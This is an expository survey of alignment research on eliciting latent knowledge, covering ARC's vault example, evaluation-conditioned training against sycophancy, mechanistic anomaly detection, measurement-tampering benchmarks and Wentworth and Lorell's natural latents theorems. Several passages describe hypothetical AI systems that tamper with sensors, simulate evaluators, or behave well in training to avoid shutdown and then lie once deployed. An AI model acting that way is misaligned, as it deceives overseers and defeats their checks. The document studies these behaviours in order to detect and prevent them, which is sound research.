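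They find this hard to believe because some cases call for a judgement about values. Suppose a robotic surgeon turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because it can't live on any food on Earth. Turning a diamond into its mirror image would not bother anyone. A method that extends "healthy" and "safe" correctly to such cases has to treat the dog and the diamond differently because people want different things from each, and the training answers contained nothing about that. They suspect that no automatic method can offer both guarantees from a narrow set of examples, though they looked for a formal proof and did not find one. They accept that people could still find human concepts in a network by studying it piece by piece.

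Readers disputed several of the premises. One replied that premise 1 already contains the missing information, because a correct answer for every strange case exists only if somebody has extended the concept to all of them. Another noticed that the set of cases seems to grow during the argument. The premises are plausible when the question is clear, but the puzzle about values only comes up when it is unclear. Premise 5 is a much stronger claim if it must also cover the unclear cases, so an incredible conclusion is a reason to doubt it.

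This second objection seems right. ARC had limited its problem to questions with unambiguous answers, and the iteration leads to no paradox for those questions. In the remaining cases, the reporter could answer "ambiguous", and a planner could stick to plans that get a clear yes. The authors reply that recognizing ambiguity also takes knowledge of what people value. For example, rotating a dog is harmless but mirroring it is fatal, and a trainer who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not think to mark the mirrored dog as a doubtful case.

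The iteration also depends on the guarantee being exact. If each round had a 1% chance of introducing a wrong yes, the chance of having none in 100 rounds would be about 37%. The authors think a considerably weaker guarantee might be enough, but a wrong yes becomes a training answer in the next round. If such errors follow a pattern, they are the kind of learnable mistakes that Friedl and colleagues describe.

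### Describing the evaluator in the prompt

Harris and colleagues leave the training feedback imperfect and try to change what a model learns from it. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training prompt describes the evaluator, including its weaknesses. After training, the developers describe a better evaluator than any the model has encountered and hope that the model answers to suit that evaluator. If the model is still an evaluation simulator, the developers can choose which evaluator it simulates.

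In one experiment on political writing, researchers created 3,240 pairs of prompts and had a model write a response to each from one of four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on these responses. One version was trained without labels, one with labels that correctly named the viewpoint, and one with the same labels shuffled, to check whether extra text alone made a difference. At test time the label was "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training. Another model graded whether the responses to 1,350 new pairs of prompts treated both political sides equally well.

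The other experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to judge whether the answer was right. If the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for objecting and $s$ for agreeing, where $s$ was the evaluator's suggestibility, from 0.5 to 1.5. The label gave the level of suggestibility, which was 0% in the test.

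| Result | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Refusals to write | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| Agreement with wrong sums | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

Correct labels helped in both experiments and shuffled labels did not, so the models were using what the labels meant. But the original Llama model was more even-handed than any of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning on slanted articles made the model less even-handed, and correct labels reversed a little under half of that loss. The grader also came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as showing only the direction of the effect. In the arithmetic experiment, the model learned to follow the label in six of nine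 training runs and remained sycophantic in the other three, so accuracy varied widely (the standard deviation was 19.3 percentage points).

The arithmetic test is also easier than it looks. Whenever $s$ was below 1, objecting to a wrong sum earned more reward than agreeing, so the training data already contained strict evaluators who rewarded the right answer. The model had to continue that pattern from 50% down to 0%. By contrast, the developers of a vault would have to describe weaknesses in their own judgement that they may not know about. The model could also apply a label such as "an evaluator who is never fooled" to new cases in more than one way, and the training data doesn't determine which.

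### Looking for unusual reasons

During 2022, ARC turned almost entirely to a different approach, which examines how a predictor makes its forecast instead of what a reporter answers. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. Researchers look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in these cases, then check whether the same explanation applies when it forecasts a diamond in a new case. If it does not, the new case is a mechanistic anomaly, and the planner can reject the plan.

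Suppose the predictor simulates physics. In trusted cases, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Now suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture still doesn't change, but only because the thief studied the diamond and made something that reflects light the same way. Even if the copy were perfect atom for atom, the usual explanation would fail. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a very large disturbance happened to restore the same arrangement.

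The method picks out the diamond's safety indirectly, as what normally causes the picture, so nobody needs to locate a concept of "diamond" in the predictor. Picking it out this way might be possible even when the predictor's ontology is unlike a person's. The method also avoids the tie in the theorem of Friedl and colleagues, because two processes with identical outputs in training can still work differently inside.

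Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Here the input may look normal while the network handles it unusually, or the reverse. ARC suggests a test in the Game of Life, on a 100-by-100 grid with two sensors. In training, whenever the second sensor goes off exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider, a moving pattern, has travelled from one to the other. A detector should notice when two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing by coincidence. ARC expects that training a classifier would solve this toy problem, since the classifier has no particular reason to learn the wrong concept. It expects that solving the problem through explanations would be harder and would teach researchers more.

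The same method might catch an AI that predicts accurately in training because it expects developers to shut it down otherwise, then gives false predictions once deployed. Its outputs in the two situations would vary for different reasons. ARC considers this application more speculative.

### Which reasons count as normal

A real network will have many reasons for predicting a diamond, and even a carefully chosen training set may give some weight to tampering. ARC proposes choosing a small number $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the total share of bad reasons. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted forecasts is a candidate for the set of good reasons. A new case passes only if every candidate set explains it.

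For example, suppose that in 90% of trusted forecasts nobody touches the diamond, in 9.9% a guard stops a thief, and in 0.1% somebody tampers with the camera. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.5%. The first two groups account for 99.9% of the forecasts, so they form a candidate set without tampering, and the method flags a new case of tampering. Every candidate set must include the guard cases, because the rest add up to only 90.1%, so a new case with a guard passes. But if guards accounted for only 0.2% of the trusted forecasts, the method would flag a new guard case too, because it can't distinguish rare, harmless reasons from bad ones.

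This becomes a serious problem when people want an AI to do something new. If nobody tried to rob the vault in training, the method may flag an ingenious new defence just as it would a fake video. ARC suggested using two sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence keeps the diamond safe, after which both sensors work as usual. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to arrange each reading, so the two agree because of the thief's plan, not the diamond. The method would therefore look for the point where the causes of both readings normally meet. ARC put the details aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

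### Heuristic arguments and measurement tampering

Nobody expects to prove mathematically that a large network's weights make objects persist from one moment to the next, so ARC works instead on heuristic arguments, which give reasons for an estimate that further reasons can overturn. ARC's paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* sets out the problem, and Mark Xu of ARC discusses it in an interview with Filan (2023). The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until an argument identifies a connection.

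Suppose a network's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

If someone then points out that the third condition always holds when the second does, the estimate rises to $10^{-12}$. ARC wants arguments that would revise estimates in this way for networks with billions of weights, where no person could list the connections.

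*Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains how a heuristic argument would help detect anomalies. Standard methods check whether a network's activations look unusual overall, but some activations matter much more than others, and the important pattern may be a combination, such as the product of three activations. An argument for why the network does well on trusted data would involve particular features, and a detector could check only those.

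Researchers have meanwhile tested simpler detectors. In 2023 Fabien Roger and colleagues published a benchmark for measurement tampering, where a system makes its measurements look good without achieving the result they are meant to measure. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), they generated stories, questions about them, the true answers, and measurements that are sometimes wrong. A trusted set contains only cases where the measurement agrees with the truth, and the detector has to find the false measurements in the remaining cases. The benchmark has the same structure as the vault example, but the researchers know every answer.

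It is hard to design such a test so that only a detector of unusual reasons can pass. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that on one related task a detector could score perfectly by identifying which of two names was in the prompt. EleutherAI had already made the task harder by training detectors on easy examples and testing them on difficult ones, and it then varied the names as well.

### ARC's position in 2025 and 2026

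ARC's theoretical work took on a more specific goal in 2025, which *Competing with sampling* sets out. ARC wants an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from an explanation of its structure, and that never does worse than sampling with the same amount of computation. Sampling here means running the network on random inputs and counting how often it does something, which is impractical for very rare events. In the example above, it would take about $10^{18}$ runs to see one catastrophe, whereas about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the three conditions separately.

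ARC calls the claim that such algorithms exist the matching sampling principle. Let $M(x)$ be the network's output on input $x$, $\pi$ the explanation, and $G$ the estimator. In the time it takes to run the network about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, the estimator has to achieve

$$\big(G(\pi,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}[M(x)]\big)^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator can take as long as about 10,000 runs of the network. If the network outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.25 and the estimate may be off by at most 0.005. ARC's final version averages the error over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, since otherwise the explanation could just be the answer.

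The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not defined formally. Suppose a network takes one of 1,024 possible inputs, and a rough argument gives an average output of 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because there is no reason yet to change the estimate of 0 for the other 924 inputs. If the output is always 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation, and the estimator needs to have it.

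The explanations do not have to make sense to people and could be as large as the network. ARC hopes an algorithm running alongside training could build the explanation in about the time training takes, which would double the computation required.

The results so far concern much simpler objects. By late 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a method that matched sampling at estimating the volume shared by randomly chosen half-spaces, and had extended it to random logical formulas and random matrices. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reports experiments on language models with one to four layers, motivated by the possibility of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. In 2026, ARC published more general methods for random products and launched a public contest to improve its estimates for small networks with random weights. Random networks have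 not learned anything, so these results don't yet show that anyone can explain a learned concept.

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, doubts that the explanations can be found. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argues that a search with limited computing power requires deciding which parts of a network's behaviour are worth explaining, and that nobody knows how to do this. ARC's side later replied that the plan has become more concrete and no longer needs such decisions, because it now uses a family of estimators, one for each computing budget. A 2026 ARC overview describes the current plan as monitoring training for new structure, turning that structure into advice for an estimator, and using the estimator to predict quantities that matter for safety. The overview warns that earlier public accounts, including Matolcsi's, leave out much of what is now central.

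Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the plan depends on two claims. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training the networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He still believes that explanations could be used to train systems on the causes of what the sensors show, as proposed in the work on the vault, but ARC has spent little time on that recently because finding any explanation at all is the harder problem. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

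## Natural latents and when two models must share a concept

ARC's counterexamples depend on predictors whose world models have no simple counterpart for human concepts. John Wentworth and David Lorell look for conditions under which this cannot happen, because every model that explains certain data must contain a given concept, whoever or whatever built it.

### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from the observation that people care about things like trees, cars and the happiness of their friends, which are all latent variables in their world models. They care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. For example, someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that the friend is alive and happy. They want this to be true, not just to believe it, even though they may never find out.

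This causes a problem when the model is wrong. Suppose a person wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just seem happy. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to the variable the person cares about, and it is unclear what an AI should do to help.

Wentworth makes this precise by treating the person as an expected utility maximizer whose world model is a Bayesian network. The pointers problem is to define what it means for variables in the world, or in another model, to correspond to the latent nodes that the utility function depends on, and to find which variables do, if any. De Blanc's agent had to carry its own goal over to its own new model, whereas here the goal belongs to a person and the better model belongs to an AI. The AI will predict poorly if it plans with the person's model, but the things the person values may not be defined in its own.

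Asking people for their opinions doesn't avoid the problem. If an AI shows people pictures from possible futures and asks them to rank the futures, they will give a low rank to any future whose pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. People's choices reveal even less about some values, because most people care about strangers their choices will never affect.

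Wentworth took the problem's name from posts by Abram Demski, who agreed with the diagnosis but not with the search for a general way to match variables between models. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, a person who disagrees has no reason to trust its plans, even if it has that person's exact utility function. Demski would have the AI learn which beliefs people would endorse on reflection and how they would want to revise a value whose object turns out not to exist. Wentworth replied that a general method probably exists, provided it can return an error instead of a false match in cases like the ghosts. He agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors.

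Another reader expected an advanced AI to understand English well enough to know what people refer to, and thought this would solve the problem. The familiar reply was that an AI may know what people mean and still pursue something else, which the reader considered a separate problem of motivation. Separating the two seems useful, and the mathematics below concerns only whether a matching variable exists.

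### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's reason for expecting a match in most cases is the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides it into three claims:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
- A wide variety of learning systems come to use approximately the same summaries.
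- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

For example, a gear consists of a huge number of vibrating atoms, but its angle summarizes everything about it that affects the rest of the gearbox. Chaos is one reason to expect such summaries to be common. If many balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions and velocities grow until nobody can predict either. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so only they remain useful for predicting the distant future.

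The claims could fail separately. The world might have short summaries that learning systems don't find, or different networks might learn the same summaries but people might have no words for them. Wentworth treats the claims about the physical world and human concepts as empirical, and hopes to establish much of the remaining one with theorems. He proposed simulating realistic systems in detail, calculating what information about one part reaches distant parts, and checking whether that information is small and recognizable. Another experiment would train various networks on the same simulation and compare what they learn. He hoped to build a program that finds the abstractions in any environment and displays them in a standard form, something like a thermometer for abstractions. The obvious way to do the calculation takes far too much computation, so the project first needed better algorithms.

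In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) distinguish the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from a mathematical account of those abstractions as information that many parts of the world carry redundantly. This distinction matters for the theorems that follow, because different minds might well share concepts even if the mathematical account is wrong. They also criticize the research programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

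### Entropy and mutual information

The account uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable $Y$ measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, since its result is easier to guess. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows $Z$. It is zero exactly when $Y$ is a function of $Z$.

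Mutual information measures how much one variable helps in guessing another:

$$I(X_1;X_2) = H(X_1) - H(X_1 \mid X_2)$$

Mutual information is zero when the variables are independent. The conditional version, $I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda)$, measures how much learning $X_2$ helps someone guess $X_1$ when they already know $\Lambda$.

### What makes a latent natural

Take two parts of the data, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as measurements from two places or times. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

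$$\text{Mediation:}\quad I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) = 0$$

$$\text{Redundancy:}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

Mediation means that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda$ contains no information found in only one part.

For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be strings of 20 random bits whose first ten bits are always identical and whose other bits are unrelated. The ten shared bits are a natural latent. Nine of them would not be, because the strings would still share a bit that the latent didn't explain. Nor would the whole first string, because its last ten bits can't be recovered from the second string. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate physical example. Measuring any sizeable region gives nearly the same temperature, and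 once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant one.

Not every pair of related variables has a natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given that common value. For two fair bits that agree 90% of the time, neither a constant latent nor a copy of one bit is close to natural. The constant meets the redundancy condition but leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. The copy meets the mediation condition, but knowing the other bit still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

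### The theorem

Let $\Lambda$ be any variable that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and let $\Lambda'$ be any variable that can be worked out from either part alone. Then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = I(\Lambda';\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) = 0$$

The equality on the left holds because the information a variable has about itself is its entire entropy. The inequality holds because $\Lambda'$ can be computed separately from $X_1$ and from $X_2$, and processing two quantities separately can't increase the information they share. The two copies of $\Lambda'$ therefore share no more information than $X_1$ and $X_2$ do. Given $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ share no information, so no uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ remains.

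*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) applies this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the data with their own latent variable, and both latents mediate between $X_1$ and $X_2$. If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure it is a function of Bob's, even if she knows nothing else about his model. Her latent has a definite value in his model too, because it can be computed from data that both models describe. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, so the two agents have the same concept up to relabelling.

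### A coin in two batches

Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7, and both are equally likely. Somebody flips it in two batches of the same size, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice's latent is the coin's bias, meaning which of the two probabilities is the true one. The batches are independent once the bias is known, so the mediation condition holds exactly. The redundancy condition depends on the number of flips:

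| Flips per batch | Uncertainty about the bias after seeing one batch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0.88 bits |
| 10 | 0.32 bits |
| 100 | 0.00006 bits |

A single head raises the probability that the bias is 0.7 only from 50% to 70%. A batch of 100 flips will usually have around 30 or around 70 heads, so it very rarely leaves real doubt about the bias. The bias is therefore almost exactly a natural latent over batches of 100 flips, but far from one over single flips.

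Suppose Bob has never thought about biases, and his latent is the exact number of heads in the first batch. This count also mediates, because the order of the heads doesn't help predict the second batch. If Bob's latent is 68, Alice can tell that the bias is almost certainly 0.7, so she can recover her concept from his model even though it isn't one of his variables. Bob can't recover his count from her concept, since a bias of 0.7 doesn't determine whether the count was 68 or 71. With one flip per batch, Bob's count can only be 0 or 1, and it leaves Alice with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the bias.

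### Approximate versions

Few interesting latents meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove that small errors have small effects. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share $\varepsilon_{med}$ bits given $\Lambda$, and each part alone leaves at most $\varepsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$, then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{med} + 2\,\varepsilon_{red}$$

For the batches of 100 flips, this is about 0.0001 bits for any latent Bob uses that mediates exactly. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* calls a variable approximately determined if its remaining entropy is close to zero, and leaves open whether this implies other senses of the phrase. Low remaining entropy does imply that the variable can be guessed reliably, because if $h$ bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most $h/2$.

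Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which a coin, whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, is flipped in two batches of 1,000. Both batches reveal the median result, which is heads if most flips in a batch were heads. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's median. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, and nearly all of it comes from coins with a bias very close to one half.

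The guarantee weakens when an agent divides the data into more than two parts, because the error bound grows with the number of parts. Wentworth and Lorell therefore advise treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observations.

### The most general conditions

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If Alice's latent mediates, and she wants a guarantee that holds for every latent Bob might use, hers must be natural. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, because once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ gives no further information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_2$ too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

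The proof of this half of the result relies on a Bob who explains the world by memorizing one part of it, which few real learners do. If two statisticians saw only one flip per batch, both would probably still think in terms of the coin's bias and understand each other. The theorem shows only that Alice could not have been certain of this in advance. Like ARC's worst-case method, it identifies what would be safe against every possible model but doesn't describe what typical models do.

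### From stochastic to deterministic latents

In the version of the paper from March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell asked when one agent's latents can be "faithfully expressed in terms of" another's. By September they were asking when one agent's latents are a function of the other's. The earlier work used a weaker redundancy condition:

$$I(\Lambda;X_2 \mid X_1) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2) = 0$$

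Under this condition, someone who has seen one part learns nothing more about $\Lambda$ from the other, but may still be uncertain about its value. Such a latent is a stochastic natural latent, and the kind defined above is deterministic. The weaker condition allows Alice to attach an unrelated coin toss to any natural latent. Bob's model has no information about the toss, so he can't recover all of her latent from his own.

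A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave a more ordinary example. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether somebody there has goose pimples. You can't tell the exact temperature from the mirror, but once you have looked at it, checking the person's skin may add almost no information. The corresponding deterministic latent is whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs up. Another reader pointed out that this works only if the mirror and the skin react at about the same temperatures.

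When the conditions hold exactly, anyone with a stochastic natural latent can construct a deterministic one. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that an approximate version also holds, and in April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof. The conjecture matters in practice because stochastic latents are easier to find in a dataset, since a researcher only has to look for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of their own, and then rewrote the paper using deterministic latents.

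Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) worked through the proof for about 20 hours before finding a fatal flaw, which they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. One step in the proof could introduce an unlimited amount of error. The theorem about Alice and Bob still held because it assumes a deterministic latent, but it no longer covered approximate stochastic latents.

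Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture, partly because they could not find a counterexample by computer. For variables with two values each, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. For variables with three values, most of the worst cases they found were near 1.79, though the search was less reliable. They also tried to prove the conjecture using the two simple latents from the example of the bits that agree 90% of the time, one constant and the other a copy. The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent had an error at least roughly as large as the better of these two. A reader ruled out this approach with two strings that are identical in their first half and unrelated in their second. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, while the errors of the constant and of either copy grow with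 the length of the strings.

In August 2026 Lorell published a proof of the conjecture. He had obtained it with the help of language models, and the proof-checking program Lean had verified it. It shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. This large factor limits the result's use. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, the proof guarantees only that the best deterministic latent has an error of at most 1.77 bits, which is more than the entropy of the coin's bias. Contributors have since reduced the factor to 96, which would lower that bound to about 0.1 bits, and one of them found that the true factor is at least 1.948. Lorell didn't write the proof out in prose because he considered it unfit for human readers, so it gives little insight into why the conjecture is true.

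### Many concepts at once

A natural latent combines everything that two parts of the data share into one variable, but a person's model of the world contains many overlapping concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation accommodates these by attaching each latent to the group of observations it influences. For example, a scatter of points might form four clusters of the same shape, grouped into two pairs. One latent can describe the shape and influence every point, another can give the centre of a pair of clusters, and another can give the centre of a single cluster.

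To score such a model, Eisenstat takes any group of observations, adds up the information in all the latents that influence at least one of them, and compares this total with the information in the observations. A model scores badly if it uses a latent full of irrelevant detail to explain a few observations. If two models score perfectly on every group, their concepts match in the following sense. Each latent in one model, taken together with all the latents attached to larger groups that include its own, is a function of the corresponding set in the other model. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case. When the scores are imperfect, some of the information in a concept may have ended up in neighbouring concepts, and the guarantee is weaker.

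### Equal predictions and the choice of parts

The theorem applies to a person and an AI only if they give the same probabilities for $X_1$ and $X_2$. They can disagree about everything else, so it may be possible to choose everyday observations that both predict well. But if the AI has discovered a way to corrupt the vault's camera that the person doesn't know about, they will disagree about the footage. If the theorem covers only the cases where they agree, it doesn't determine how the AI's version of a concept extends to cases where they disagree, and training a reporter on easy cases doesn't determine this either.

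The choice of $X_1$ and $X_2$ matters just as much. In the small vault network from the first section, the diamond is present with probability 0.8 and somebody has tampered with the camera with probability 0.1. If we add a pressure plate that the same tampering falsifies, both sensors indicate a diamond whenever the diamond is there or somebody has tampered. "The sensors indicate a diamond" is then an exact natural latent over the two sensors, but "the diamond is there" is not. Either sensor leaves about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, and the diamond's presence fails to explain about 0.09 bits of what the sensors share, because it leaves out the tampering. The theorem therefore guarantees that any model which explains the sensors contains the appearance of a diamond, which is all a human simulator needs.

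Choosing two regions of the stone would give a better result, because the arrangement of atoms in either region reveals whether the stone is diamond. But someone would have to identify those regions in the AI's model, which requires solving part of the original problem. Other divisions can exclude good concepts. For example, temperature is a natural latent over the left and right halves of a gas, but not over the positions and velocities of its particles, because in an ideal gas the positions contain no information about temperature. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some division, and acknowledge that they would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

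### Existence of a translation and the cost of finding it

Bob's latent also has to mediate, which is less restrictive than it may seem. Suppose a neural network receives the first 100 flips and forecasts the next 100 as well as anyone could. All the information it uses passes through each middle layer, so the activations of any one of them mediate between the two batches. They must therefore determine the bias almost exactly, even if no single activation resembles it. This result about learned world models requires no assumption about how the network works internally.

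But the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the function from activations to bias may be. Entropy measures what someone with unlimited computing power could work out. Suppose Alice's latent is a prime and Bob's is the product of that prime and a larger one. Hers is a function of his, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute it when the primes are large enough. ARC's concern about ontology mismatch was that a translation might be too long or too hard to learn, and a proof that some translation exists doesn't address it.

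Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect simpler translations. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, since every other mediator determines it. A system that can pass only limited information from one stage of its computation to the next therefore benefits from passing on the natural latent and little else. The natural latent is also the largest variable that each part reveals, which makes it useful to a system that must handle missing or faulty inputs. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuition to test, and comparisons of separately trained networks provide some evidence about it.

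### Ghosts, diamonds and human welfare

Wentworth used ghosts as an example of a concept that refers to nothing real, but "ghost" may well be a natural latent over two collections of ghost stories, which share features such as pale figures and haunted houses. Any model that explains both collections would then contain the concept. This would help an AI understand what someone who worries about ghosts has in mind, but the AI still couldn't make ghosts happy, because they don't exist. Whether a concept is natural depends on the data, so a concept shared by models of human writing may reflect how people talk rather than what exists.

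Diamond is a more favourable case. The theorem requires only that each of the two parts reveal the concept, so "diamond" doesn't have to cover everything that two halves of a stone have in common. For the same reason, the theorem can't settle borderline cases. If some stones consist of carbon-12 and others of carbon-14, either half of a stone shows which kind it is, so a model that explains both halves must contain this distinction as well as the one between diamond and graphite. Whoever sets the goal still has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as diamond.

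Human welfare is much harder to fit into this scheme. It is difficult to name two parts of the world that would each reveal how well a person's life is going, because a smile can be a grimace, as Wentworth notes, and some suffering leaves few traces. Two people can also agree on every fact about somebody's day and disagree about whether it was a good one. Wentworth has put at least 85% probability on the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he is less sure that human values themselves are. If only the first claim is true, an AI could share people's concepts of friendship and pain, but people would still have to specify how much each matters.

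## Evidence that separately trained networks form similar concepts

The natural latent theorem guarantees that some concepts exist in every model that explains the same data, but it doesn't limit how complicated the translation between two models can be. If real networks with different designs and training data arrange the same inputs in similar ways, that suggests translations between them may be simple.

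A network represents an input as a vector, the list of activations in one of its layers. Researchers compare two networks by looking at how each arranges the same set of inputs, for instance which ones it places close together. Comparing the vectors number by number is pointless, because the third activation in one network has no connection with the third in another, and the lists may differ in length.

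### Comparing nearest neighbours

To calculate the mutual nearest-neighbour score, researchers find the $k$ closest neighbours of each input in each network and average the share that the two networks have in common:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of neighbours of input $i$ in network A. Suppose a vision model receives photographs of five materials, a language model receives their descriptions, and each model places the materials along a line. With $k = 2$:

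| Material | Position (vision) | Position (language) | Neighbours (vision) | Neighbours (language) | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0 | 0 | Glass, diamond | Glass, diamond | 2 |
| Glass | 1 | 2 | Ice, diamond | Ice, diamond | 2 |
| Diamond | 3 | 7 | Glass, ice | Graphite, coal | 0 |
| Graphite | 8 | 8 | Coal, diamond | Diamond, coal | 2 |
| Coal | 10 | 10 | Graphite, diamond | Graphite, diamond | 2 |

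The models share eight of ten neighbours, so the score is 0.8, even though they have none of diamond's neighbours in common. Random neighbours would give 0.5 on average, because each material's two neighbours are drawn from only four others. With $k = 1$ the score falls to 0.6 and the chance level to 0.25. With $k = 4$ the score is always 1.

Other measures use all the distances. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the main directions in which the vectors vary.

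### The platonic representation hypothesis

In the best-known claim of convergence, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's account of an ideal reality behind appearances.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models on photographs of places and found that models that did well on a range of other visual tasks were more similar to each other than weak models were. It then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images.

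The highest agreement was low in absolute terms, at about 0.16 out of 1. With $k = 10$, this means the two networks shared an average of 1.6 of ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues do not settle whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealized world in which every event has exactly one image and one description. Networks in this world learn to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under some further conditions, the best such network has vectors $f(x)$ with

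$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

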